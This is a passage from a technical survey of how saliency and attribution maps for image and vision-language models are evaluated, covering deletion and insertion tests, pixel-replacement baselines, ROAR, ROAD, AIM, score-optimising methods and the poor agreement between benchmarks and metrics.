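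Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two standard versions of this test together with RISE. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Make a saliency map for one image and one class, and rank the pixels or patches by importance.
2. Replace the highest-ranked ones with a baseline, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image.
3. Record the model's confidence in the class.
4. Continue down the ranking until nothing of the image is left.
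5. Plot confidence against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A low deletion score is good, because it means that confidence fell early. The insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the pixels in the same order, so there a high score is good. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write both scores as averages over $N$ steps. If $m_k$ is a mask that is 1 on the top $k$ pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $x'$ is the baseline, then

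$$\text{del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x \odot (1-m_k) + x' \odot m_k\big), \qquad \text{ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\big(x \odot m_k + x' \odot (1-m_k)\big)$$

Suppose an image consists of four patches and the model's confidence is 0.9. Removing the patches in the order given by map A produces confidences of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The order given by map B produces 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Joining the points with straight lines gives these areas:

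$$A: \tfrac14(0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30, \qquad B: \tfrac14(0.85 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.15) = 0.475$$

Map A is better because removing its top patch lowered the model's confidence by 0.5, while removing map B's top patch lowered it by only 0.1. The formula above leaves out the untouched image and would give map A 0.20 and map B 0.375. The ranking is the same, but scores calculated under different conventions are not comparable.

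Both scores use only the ranking of the pixels, so a map that puts nearly all importance on one pixel gets the same score as a map that spreads it almost evenly, if they rank the pixels alike. The tests also cannot settle every disagreement between methods. For the two-pixel function discussed earlier, every map has a deletion score of 0.75 because the two pixels are interchangeable.

If both tests use the same baseline, the deletion curve of a ranking is the insertion curve of the reversed ranking, read backwards. A random order should therefore score the same on both tests on average, which makes it a useful reference. A map whose insertion score is lower than its deletion score would do better with its ranking reversed.

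Some researchers remove the least important pixels first, so a high score is good. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses this version for its main comparison, in which SEAMS scored 68.1 out of 100 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The standard deviation between images was 14.3, so a single image's score is weak evidence of how well a method works.

### What replaces a removed pixel

As with SHAP, the tester has to fill in whatever is missing. A black square over a dog's face removes the face but also adds four sharp edges, which makes the image out-of-distribution, or unlike those the model was trained on. The model's confidence may fall because the evidence is missing or because the image looks strange, and the score does not distinguish the two. In synthetic images, researchers can remove a whole object part and leave the scene intact, but they cannot do this with a photograph.

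The effect can be large enough to reverse a verdict. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared three kinds of replacement on three convolutional networks, using pet photographs, ImageNet and brain MRI scans. They removed up to half of each image, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy on untouched images, $a_k^{\text{top}}$ and $a_k^{\text{bottom}}$ the accuracies after $k$ steps from either end, and $a_{\text{all}}$ the accuracy when every pixel has been replaced. Two of their scores are

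$$\text{loss} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_0 - a_k^{\text{top}}}{a_0 - a_{\text{all}}}, \qquad \text{gap} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k^{\text{bottom}} - a_k^{\text{top}}}{a_0 - a_{\text{all}}}$$

Higher is better for both. The table gives averages over all networks and datasets for replacing pixels with zeros, with values interpolated from their neighbours, and with the adversarial values described below. SmoothGrad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that averages over noisy copies of the image.

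| Ranking | Loss, zeros | Loss, interpolation | Loss, adversarial | Gap, zeros | Gap, interpolation | Gap, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 | 0.555 | 0.596 | 0.533 |
| SmoothGrad-CAM++ | 0.758 | 0.798 | 0.728 | 0.536 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Plain gradient | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.667 | 0.314 | 0.426 | 0.362 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.394 | 0.430 | 0.396 |
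| Random | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 | −0.001 | 0.022 | 0.000 |

When zeros replaced the removed pixels, removing Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels lowered the networks' accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Judged by that column alone, Grad-CAM would seem worthless and integrated gradients the best method. Filling in the pixels by interpolation reverses the order and puts Grad-CAM far ahead of random. This is probably because a random or speckled ranking scatters holes over the whole picture and damages every edge, while Grad-CAM removes one compact area. The gap between removing top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels is less misleading because the strangeness of the altered images affects both, but it also changes with what replaces the pixels.

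### Attempts to repair the test

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in 2018. The tester computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with a fixed value, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images with pixels removed, a drop in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar images. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking in this benchmark.

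ROAR takes a lot of computation because each method and each share of removed pixels needs its own training run. It also tests a different network from the one the map explains. If the original network recognised a bird by its beak, a network trained on beakless birds can learn to use the wings. Accuracy then stays high even though the map correctly marked the beak. The holes can also carry information, a problem that Hsieh and colleagues mention for removal tests in general. If a method cuts out every guitar along its outline, the new network can recognise guitars by the shape of the hole.

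ROAD, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues published in 2022, needs no retraining and makes the holes harder to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise:

$$x'_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_j + \epsilon_i$$

In Hsieh and colleagues' variant, the four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Interpolation can restore information that the tester meant to remove. A missing pixel in a clear sky returns almost unchanged, and the broad shape of an object may remain as a blur. Hsieh and colleagues checked for such effects with random rankings, for which the gap should be zero. With interpolation, the gap averaged 0.022 on images and varied far more between networks and datasets than with the other two replacements.

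Vision transformers allow a cleaner removal, because each patch collects information from the others in proportion to its attention weights. The tester can set the weights for a removed patch to zero by adding a term $m_j$ to the formula that computes them:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j + m_j)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l + m_l)}, \qquad m_j = -\infty \text{ for a removed patch, otherwise } 0$$

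Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of numbers that the network computes for patches $i$ and $j$. No other patch can then use information from the removed one, and no invented pixels replace it. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled form of removal, but note that medical imaging researchers seldom use it. The method works only for transformers and only for whole patches. A network that has always received a complete set of patches may respond oddly to a partial one, so attention masking reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but may not eliminate it.

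The newest proposal is AIM, short for Adversarial Information Masking, by Hsieh and colleagues. They first build an adversarial twin of the whole image, a copy with small changes that make the network fail. Starting from a slightly noisy copy, they repeatedly move every pixel in the direction that raises the network's error $\mathcal{L}$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

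The symbol $y$ is the true label, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the copy within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. They take ten steps and choose $\epsilon$ so that the complete twin reduces accuracy to about chance. They "remove" a pixel by replacing its value with the twin's, which leaves no black patches or reconstructed content.

AIM passes the check with random rankings, with an average gap of 0.000, but on images, replacement with zeros does equally well. Hsieh and colleagues also ranked the attribution methods twice, by removal from the top and by removal from the bottom, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. AIM had the highest rank correlation for five of the nine combinations of network and image dataset, and interpolation had the highest for the other four. On ImageNet, the correlations were 0.76 to 0.82 for interpolation and 0.49 to 0.61 for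 AIM. On the brain scans, AIM stayed between 0.54 and 0.64, while interpolation fell to about zero for one network. Zeros did worst on ImageNet, where all three correlations were negative, meaning that the two removal orders tended to favour opposite methods.

This is good evidence against replacing pixels with zeros, but it does not establish AIM as the best replacement for images. Under AIM, SmoothGrad-CAM++ ranks above Grad-CAM based on gaps of 0.538 and 0.533, each with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Adversarial values also exploit a network's weaknesses, so AIM may find the pixels that make the network easiest to fool, which may not be the ones it normally relies on. Hsieh and colleagues did not test transformers, and they call for tests on images whose relevant features are known.

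### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues used a medical classifier to compare strategies for replacing removed pixels. Their data came from the public part of the ODELIA Breast MRI Challenge 2025 dataset, which contains 1,022 scans of single breasts labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They trained on 792 scans, validated on 114 and tested on 116, keeping each patient's scans in the same split.

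An MRI scan is a three-dimensional volume. Their model, a Medical Slice Transformer, treats it as a series of flat slices. A pretrained vision transformer, DINOv3, extracts features from each slice, and another transformer combines the slices into a prediction. The researchers applied seven attribution methods:

- **Last-layer attention** shows how much attention the final layer pays to each patch.
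- **Attention rollout** combines the attention weights of all layers.
- **Grad-SAM** weights the attention maps by the gradients of a class score.
- **Gradient attention rollout** adds gradients to attention rollout.
- **GMAR** also combines rollout with gradients, and comes in two versions that measure the size of the gradient differently.
- **Grad-CAM** treats the patches as the cells of a feature map.
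- **HiResCAM** multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, where Grad-CAM averages the gradients first.

Last-layer attention and attention rollout produce one map for the whole prediction. The other five methods produce class-specific maps, which Poolpol and colleagues tested with four kinds of replacement: "black" (−10 on the normalised brightness scale), "white" (10), the darkest value in each image, and attention masking. The "black" and "white" values were well outside the range of the test images. They removed 5% of the patches at a time and averaged the deletion scores, where lower is better, over the three classes.

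| Method | Black | Darkest value in image | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| GMAR, both versions | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random order scored 0.355. Every method's 95% confidence interval overlapped that of the random order, so the test could not distinguish the saliency maps from a random order. With attention masking, the random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336, a difference well outside the confidence intervals.

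The best methods' scores hardly improved between the first column and the last. The random order's score changed much more, because removing arbitrary patches did much less harm when they weren't replaced with black. A deletion score therefore means little without the score of a random order under the same replacement. For example, a score of 0.35 is no better than chance with black patches, but close to the best result with attention masking.

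In tests by Poolpol and colleagues, gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM took the top two places under all four replacement strategies, with the differences between them within the margin of error. HiResCAM always came last. The choice of replacement affected the order of the methods less than it affected whether the test could distinguish them from chance. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement.

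The ranking also depended somewhat on the choice of score. With attention masking, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, at 0.637 against 0.621 for gradient attention rollout and 0.505 for a random order. Over only the first 30% of the deletion steps, gradient attention rollout was slightly ahead, at 0.110 against 0.117 for Grad-CAM. A viewer could not have predicted the scores from the maps. In scans without a lesion, these two methods drew visibly different maps but had similar scores. The class-specific maps all highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, yet their scores differed considerably.

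A comparison between class-specific maps and maps of the whole prediction raises a separate problem. The deletion test tracks confidence in one class, which favours a method that knows which class that is. To put the methods on an equal footing, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class did not cancel. They then repeated the deletion test with attention masking:

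| Method | Map for one class | Map averaged over classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| Last-layer attention | Not available | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | Not available | 0.413 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| GMAR, both versions | about 0.446 | about 0.446 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |

Grad-CAM fell from joint first place to last, and most of the other methods ended up with similar scores. Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from knowing the class rather than from finding evidence better. The averaging may also have damaged Grad-CAM in some other way, and they do not claim that averaging is the best way to make such maps. GMAR's single-class score is 0.412 in one of their comparisons and about 0.446 in the other. The lower figure matches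 Grad-SAM's almost exactly, including the confidence interval, so it may be a copying error.

The model classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. It did best on malignant cases, but still found just 53% of them. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this does not invalidate the comparison, because a faithful map should reflect a poor model's reasoning as well as a good one's. This is true by definition. They add that the ranking may not hold for stronger models. Because 43% of the predictions were wrong, it also matters whether a test tracks the predicted class or the true one, and they list this among the choices that can affect such tests.

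### Maps built to win the test

A method that finds important regions by removing them has an advantage in a test that removes regions. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, saw this in networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They covered the cells of a grid one at a time and used the loss of confidence as the map, much as occlusion does. This map did best when they deleted the top 20% of the pixels in the target region. A gradient method with broader maps did best in the insertion test, so they advise against ranking methods by insertion alone.

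Some recent methods go further and optimise the scores directly. Schinagl and colleagues trained a separate network, AHA, to draw maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. The obstacle is the ranking step. A small change in a map either leaves the order of the pixels alone or flips it abruptly, so there is no slope for training to follow. AHA replaces the sorting with a soft version, in which each region belongs partly to several ranks. The masks then change smoothly with the map, and training can minimise

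$$\mathcal{L} = \text{del}_{\text{soft}} - \text{ins}_{\text{soft}}$$

plus a small penalty for isolated peaks. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on single pixels would teach AHA to exploit fine-grained artefacts that happen to upset the classifier. They therefore rank the cells of a grid, from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28, and vary its size and position during training. The warning applies to the scores as well as to AHA, since it means that a map can get an excellent deletion score by attacking the network.

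AHA did well on the scores it was trained for. On 50,000 ImageNet images and the transformer ViT-B/16, its deletion score was 0.138, against 0.286 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for the best competing method, TIS, which makes its maps by running the transformer on subsets of the image's patches. Three extra training steps on each test image lowered AHA's deletion score to 0.122 and raised its insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649, compared with 0.638 for TIS.

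Schinagl and colleagues also used ROAD, a test AHA was not trained on, to compare the methods on a subset of 5,000 images. The table shows the difference between the good and bad directions of each test. MDA is another method that optimises the deletion and insertion scores, using a separate search for each image.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD, bottom-first minus top-first |
|---|---|---|
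| AHA, without extra steps | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |

AHA still led on ROAD, so its success is not only a result of its training goal. But its lead over TIS shrank from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA dropped from second place to third. The two columns have different scales, but this does not affect the change in order. Much of the advantage on the optimised scores did not carry over to a test that replaces removed pixels differently.

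Another weakness of AHA is that, once trained, it draws a map from the image and the class name without using the classifier's weights. Schinagl and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 further on images in which a small white circle marked every pair of sunglasses, until it recognised all sunglasses with the circle. AHA, trained on the original classifier, still highlighted ordinary features of the class. The circle appeared in the map only during the extra steps, which pass information back through the altered classifier. Without those steps, AHA would also fail the weight-scrambling test unless it were retrained for the scrambled network.

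Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, search for a good order instead of training a network to predict one. They divide an image into 50 superpixels. A greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and keeps the one that most improves

$$G(S) = s_{\text{ins}}(S) + \big(1 - s_{\text{del}}(S)\big)$$

where $s_{\text{ins}}(S)$ is the class probability when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and $s_{\text{del}}(S)$ is the probability when only they are missing. This takes about 1,700 runs of the model per image. PhaseWin skips unpromising regions and needs about half as many. The table gives results for 5,000 images that CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly. The last column is μ-fidelity, a related score that removes random sets of regions and correlates each set's total importance with the fall in the output.

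| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | μ-fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 0.172 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 0.151 |
| Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.478 | 0.188 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.421 | 0.501 | 0.189 |

Greedy search has the best insertion and deletion scores by a wide margin, as expected, because it chooses each region by its effect on those scores. The plain gradient and integrated gradients have lower insertion than deletion scores, so their rankings would score better if reversed. Yet these two methods have the highest μ-fidelity. The set-up may explain part of this contradiction, because Gu and colleagues had to combine pixel values into region scores for the gradient methods, while the search methods produce only an order. All the μ-fidelity values are also low.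 Even with these caveats, which method counts as most faithful depends on the removal test used.

Regions that can produce an answer on their own are not necessarily the ones that decided the answer for the whole image. For images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified, greedy search found sets of regions that raised the probability of the true class to an average peak of 0.74. When the search targeted the wrong class, the average peak was 0.89.

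SEAMS, the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, has a similar aim. It searches for the smallest mask that keeps the network's output close to the original when distorted and blurred copies of the image fill the area outside it. When only SEAMS's top 10% of pixels were kept and the others were interpolated as in ROAD, ViT-B/16 gave the target class an average probability of 74%, compared with 56% for the best competing method. In a trial on 100 images, extending the optimisation from 50 to 500 steps improved the main deletion score from 64.9 to 68.3 but lowered the ROAD result from 79.6% to 73.1%.

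Maps can also score equally well and still mark very different areas. SEAMS had a deletion score of 0.257 on a small vision transformer and 0.258 on a small convolutional network, but the areas it marked for the two networks overlapped by only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated runs on the same network overlapped by about 0.6, so chance in the optimisation does not explain the difference. The two networks seem to depend on different pixels. A mask of this kind also leaves out evidence that the network may use but does not need. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, SEAMS may mark only one strawberry because one is enough for the network to classify the picture.

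### Tests on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and writes an answer, so there is no single class whose confidence a tester could follow. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, follow the probability of the model's own answer instead. They let Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model, respond to the full image. Then they remove or restore pixels and calculate how likely the model finds that same response, using the average log-likelihood $\ell$ of its tokens, the words or word pieces that make it up. Since a model can guess many words from the text alone, they measure the result against a blank image:

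$$\text{score}(z) = 100 \times \frac{\ell(z) - \ell(\text{blank})}{\ell(x) - \ell(\text{blank})}$$

Here $x$ is the full image and $z$ is the altered one. The full image scores 100 and the blank one scores 0. Gong and colleagues sampled 1,000 images from each of three datasets and compared seven methods. Their own method adds up each image patch's direct contributions to the score of each word. They designed it for speed and concede that slower methods may be more faithful. On photographs from the captioning dataset COCO, deleting the 30% of pixels ranked highest lowered the score to 50.3 with their method, 52.9 with a version of LRP for transformers and 78.3 with Grad-CAM.

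The replacement problem also affected the insertion test. With only the top 5% of pixels visible, all seven methods scored about 0 on COCO. On another dataset, OpenPSG, they scored between −2.7 and −11.8, which means that showing the supposedly most important pixels made the original response less likely than showing none. A few fragments on an empty canvas may disrupt the model's output more than the empty canvas does. If so, we can learn little about the maps from the early part of the insertion curve.

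Gu and colleagues deal with predictable words by choosing which ones to follow. They ran Qwen2.5-VL on 275 COCO images, selected some of the words in each caption and recorded their average probability as regions disappeared or returned. They also calculated separate scores for words whose probability depends noticeably on the image. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the results were as follows:

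| Method | Insertion, all selected words | Deletion, all selected words | Insertion, image-dependent words | Deletion, image-dependent words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.628 | 0.435 | 0.572 | 0.282 |
| PhaseWin | 0.616 | 0.447 | 0.554 | 0.297 |
| RISE | 0.554 | 0.502 | 0.461 | 0.377 |
| Plain gradient | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.421 | 0.415 |

Restricting the test to image-dependent words separates the methods more clearly, because the other words remain likely however the image is changed. The plain gradient's insertion and deletion scores are almost equal with or without this restriction, as they would be if the pixels were added or removed in random order.

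## Whether the maps and the scores agree with one another

The many scores for faithfulness often rank the same maps differently. Psychologists have a similar problem, because they can't check an intelligence test against a person's true intelligence. In psychometrics, they therefore distinguish a test's validity (whether it measures what it is meant to measure) from its reliability (whether it gives consistent results). Researchers can check reliability without knowing the true values. A reliable test may still be invalid, but a test has to be reliable to be valid, as Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) point out in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*.

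### Images as examiners

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this idea to removal scores. In their analogy, the network is the person tested, each saliency method is a test, and each image is an examiner who gives all the tests. They checked three kinds of agreement:

- **Between images:** whether a score puts the methods in the same order on every image.
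- **Between methods:** whether the images on which one method scores well are also those on which the others do.
- **Between scores:** whether two scores for the same quality rise and fall together when applied to one method's maps.

For the first kind they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between the images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same order, about 0 if the orders are random, and negative if the images systematically contradict one another.

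One way to measure disagreement between rankings is to average the squared difference between the ranks that two images give the same method. Suppose two images rank three methods, agree on the best one and swap the other two. The rank differences are 0, 1 and 1, so the observed disagreement is $D_o = 2/3$. Two ranks drawn at random from the six have an average squared difference of 1.6, which gives $\alpha = 1 - 0.667/1.6 = 0.58$. With many images, alpha nearly equals the average rank correlation between two images' rankings. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

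The experiment used a small convolutional network and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It compared four saliency methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, a fast version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. An edge detector served as a control. Two of the scores measured how the network's confidence fell as pixels were removed, one starting with the highest-ranked pixels and the other with the lowest-ranked. The third was the correlation between each pixel's claimed importance and the fall in confidence when only that pixel was changed. The table gives alpha for the four saliency methods, with 100 of the 1,024 pixels removed for the first two scores.

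| Score | Replacement with mean colour | Replacement with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the top | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Removal from the bottom | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to 0.48, because the detector ranked low on nearly every image in that test. No setting reached 0.65.

A benchmark's average ranking can be reliable even when alpha is low. The Spearman–Brown formula, from psychometrics, gives the reliability of an average over $N$ examiners as $N\alpha/(1 + (N-1)\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.13$ and 100 images as the examiners, this is 0.94, so a second set of 100 images would probably produce much the same average order. The order on any single image remains hard to predict. Such a benchmark can help a developer choose a method for thousands of images, but it is little help to a doctor who needs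 the best map for one scan.

The scores also agreed poorly with one another. The correlation between the single-pixel score and removal from the top ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the plain gradient. Removal from the top and removal from the bottom were positively correlated for every method, from 0.11 to 0.77. They should be negatively correlated, because a good map should produce a large fall in confidence when the top-ranked pixels are removed first and a small fall when the bottom-ranked pixels are. One likely reason for the positive correlations is that some images lose their classification easily whichever pixels are removed first, in which case the measurements partly reflect the image and not the map.

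The edge detector performed among the best in the test that removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, although it does not use the network. It ranks large areas of uniform colour low, and replacing them with the mean colour removes little information. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and one dataset, and they present their results as a warning rather than a general verdict on these scores.

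Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, repeated the alpha test with 12 methods, eight scores and five datasets, using the convolutional network ResNet-50. Alpha depended heavily on the score. On photographs of cars, it was 0.61 for a score computed by hiding the regions a map ranks low and 0.07 for one computed by hiding the regions it ranks high.

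They suspected that the altered images were too unfamiliar to the networks, so they added masked images to the training data. They also tried adversarial images and a training objective that discourages overconfidence. Combining all three raised alpha by an average of 0.08. With masked images and the new objective, the lower value for cars rose from 0.07 to 0.36, but the higher one fell from 0.61 to 0.50. Among four methods that alter the input, RISE had the best deletion score on about 60% of bird photographs before the same change in training and on more than 80% after it. Unfamiliar images therefore seem to cause part of the inconsistency. However, the improvement applies to specially trained networks, and most users want to explain a network that already exists.

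### Large comparisons

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presented LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 scores. Eleven scores measure faithfulness, six measure stability and three measure complexity, or how concise a map is. The image part covers ImageNet, retinal scans and satellite pictures, each with two convolutional networks and a transformer. It also includes three-dimensional data, which brings the benchmark's total to 7,560 combinations.

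Klein and colleagues tested whether scores meant to measure the same quality ranked each method more consistently than chance would. The faithfulness scores did so in 44% of cases on average, and the stability scores in 40%. Guided backpropagation ranked first of 17 methods on two faithfulness scores and last on ROAD. Occlusion ranged from second to sixteenth. A researcher can therefore make either method look excellent or poor by choosing which one or two scores to use.

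The three complexity scores passed in every case, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because all three treat each pixel separately. As a result, Grad-CAM's compact blobs get higher complexity scores than LRP's scattered pixels. The scores are therefore reliable but probably not valid.

No method did well on every quality and type of data. Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over baselines drawn from the dataset. On images, its average rank was 5.9 for faithfulness and 4.2 for stability. Rankings mostly carried over from one dataset or network to another. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, whose ranks changed more between networks, and LRP.

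Kowsar and colleagues found much less transfer in their 2026 benchmark, which ranked 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets with six scores: insertion, deletion, infidelity, sensitivity to small disturbances, and two information curves. Infidelity compares the change in output that a map predicts with the actual change. The information curves track confidence or accuracy as a blurred image regains its top-ranked regions. The table gives some of the average ranks, where 1 is best and 11 is worst.

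| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CT | ViT-Base, ImageNet | ViT-Base, CT | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 2.17 | 4.00 | 6.17 | 4.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 4.50 | 7.33 | 2.83 | 7.56 |
| Occlusion | 4.00 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 4.44 |
| Plain gradient | 8.50 | 4.83 | 7.00 | 5.44 | 5.83 | 4.50 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was the best method for ImageNet and the worst for CT images. Across all image types, the best method was SmoothGrad on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on the transformer ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad ranked second to last on ViT-Base.

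Some of these figures are doubtful. In the detailed results that Kowsar and colleagues published with the benchmark, Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 4.50, not 2.67, and the individual scores support the higher figure. Its ranks on the three CT datasets are 7.33, 8.50 and 8.50, so its rank still declines, but by less. For CLIP on ImageNet, SmoothGrad ranks 5.50 in the detailed results, behind several other methods. The two information curves also have identical values throughout the ImageNet results and the ResNet-50 results, so the average counts one measurement twice. On two medical datasets, both curves equal 0.500 for every method on ResNet-50, because the network put all the images in one class.

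Averaging ranks also hides disagreements between metrics. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of the 11 methods and the worst deletion score, but its average rank was 4.50.

The two benchmarks conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that Grad-CAM's rank changes with the setting. Klein and colleagues left SmoothGrad, the other method whose rank changed most, out of their main comparison. They also ranked faithfulness and stability separately, while Kowsar and colleagues combined them into one score. With a combined score, a faithful but unstable method can move up or down the ranking when either quality changes.

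In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) compared fifteen methods on nine scores, using three datasets and two models, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Besides removal scores, they used the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-ranked pixel lies on the object. They also measured how similar a method's maps are for two classes. A similarity near 1 means the map hardly depends on the class. The faithfulness correlation in the table compares the total importance of random sets of pixels with the fall in the model's output when those pixels are removed.

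| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0.837 | 0.980 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.218 | −0.002 | 0.909 | 0.860 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients, one noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
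| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

The first two rows cover only ResNet-50. Guided Grad-CAM scored best in the pointing game, so it finds objects well. But its faithfulness correlation was about zero and its maps changed little with the class, so it doesn't track what affects the network's output.

The last row is Kavak and Wachinger's own proposal, which averages integrated gradients over 16 images of random noise. It came first on seven of the nine scores and second on the other two, so scores do not always disagree. The removal scores may favour it because they replace pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is probably close to the average grey of random noise. That would not explain its good result for similarity between classes, since that score does not involve removing pixels. Despite these rankings, its faithfulness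 correlation was only 0.207.

### Different maps for the same prediction

Researchers can compare the maps directly instead of comparing their scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the importance numbers were not comparable between methods. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

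Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement is the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top $k$:

$$\text{agreement}(A, B, k) = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only features in the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only features with the same sign in both. Another measure, rank correlation, compares the order of all features.

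For images on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, some pairs of methods agreed closely and others hardly at all. LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what two random maps would have, and other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

This contrast is partly due to the units each method scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored the same few superpixels and used almost the same linear fit. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and two maps can highlight the same object in different speckles and still have a pixel-by-pixel correlation near zero. Maps with a correlation of 0.001 could therefore still look related to a viewer, but the fine detail of both can't be relied on.

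Practitioners have no settled way to deal with disagreement. Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts reoffending from seven features. In 86% of the responses, participants either followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

### Unreliable methods or different questions

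These disagreements may mean that many methods are unreliable, or that the methods answer different questions, as they did for the two-pixel function, where correct calculations gave scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a version of the second interpretation testable. It classifies the questions a map may answer by whether they concern a class by itself ("Why a husky?") or a contrast ("Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a single class or a group of classes, such as dogs.

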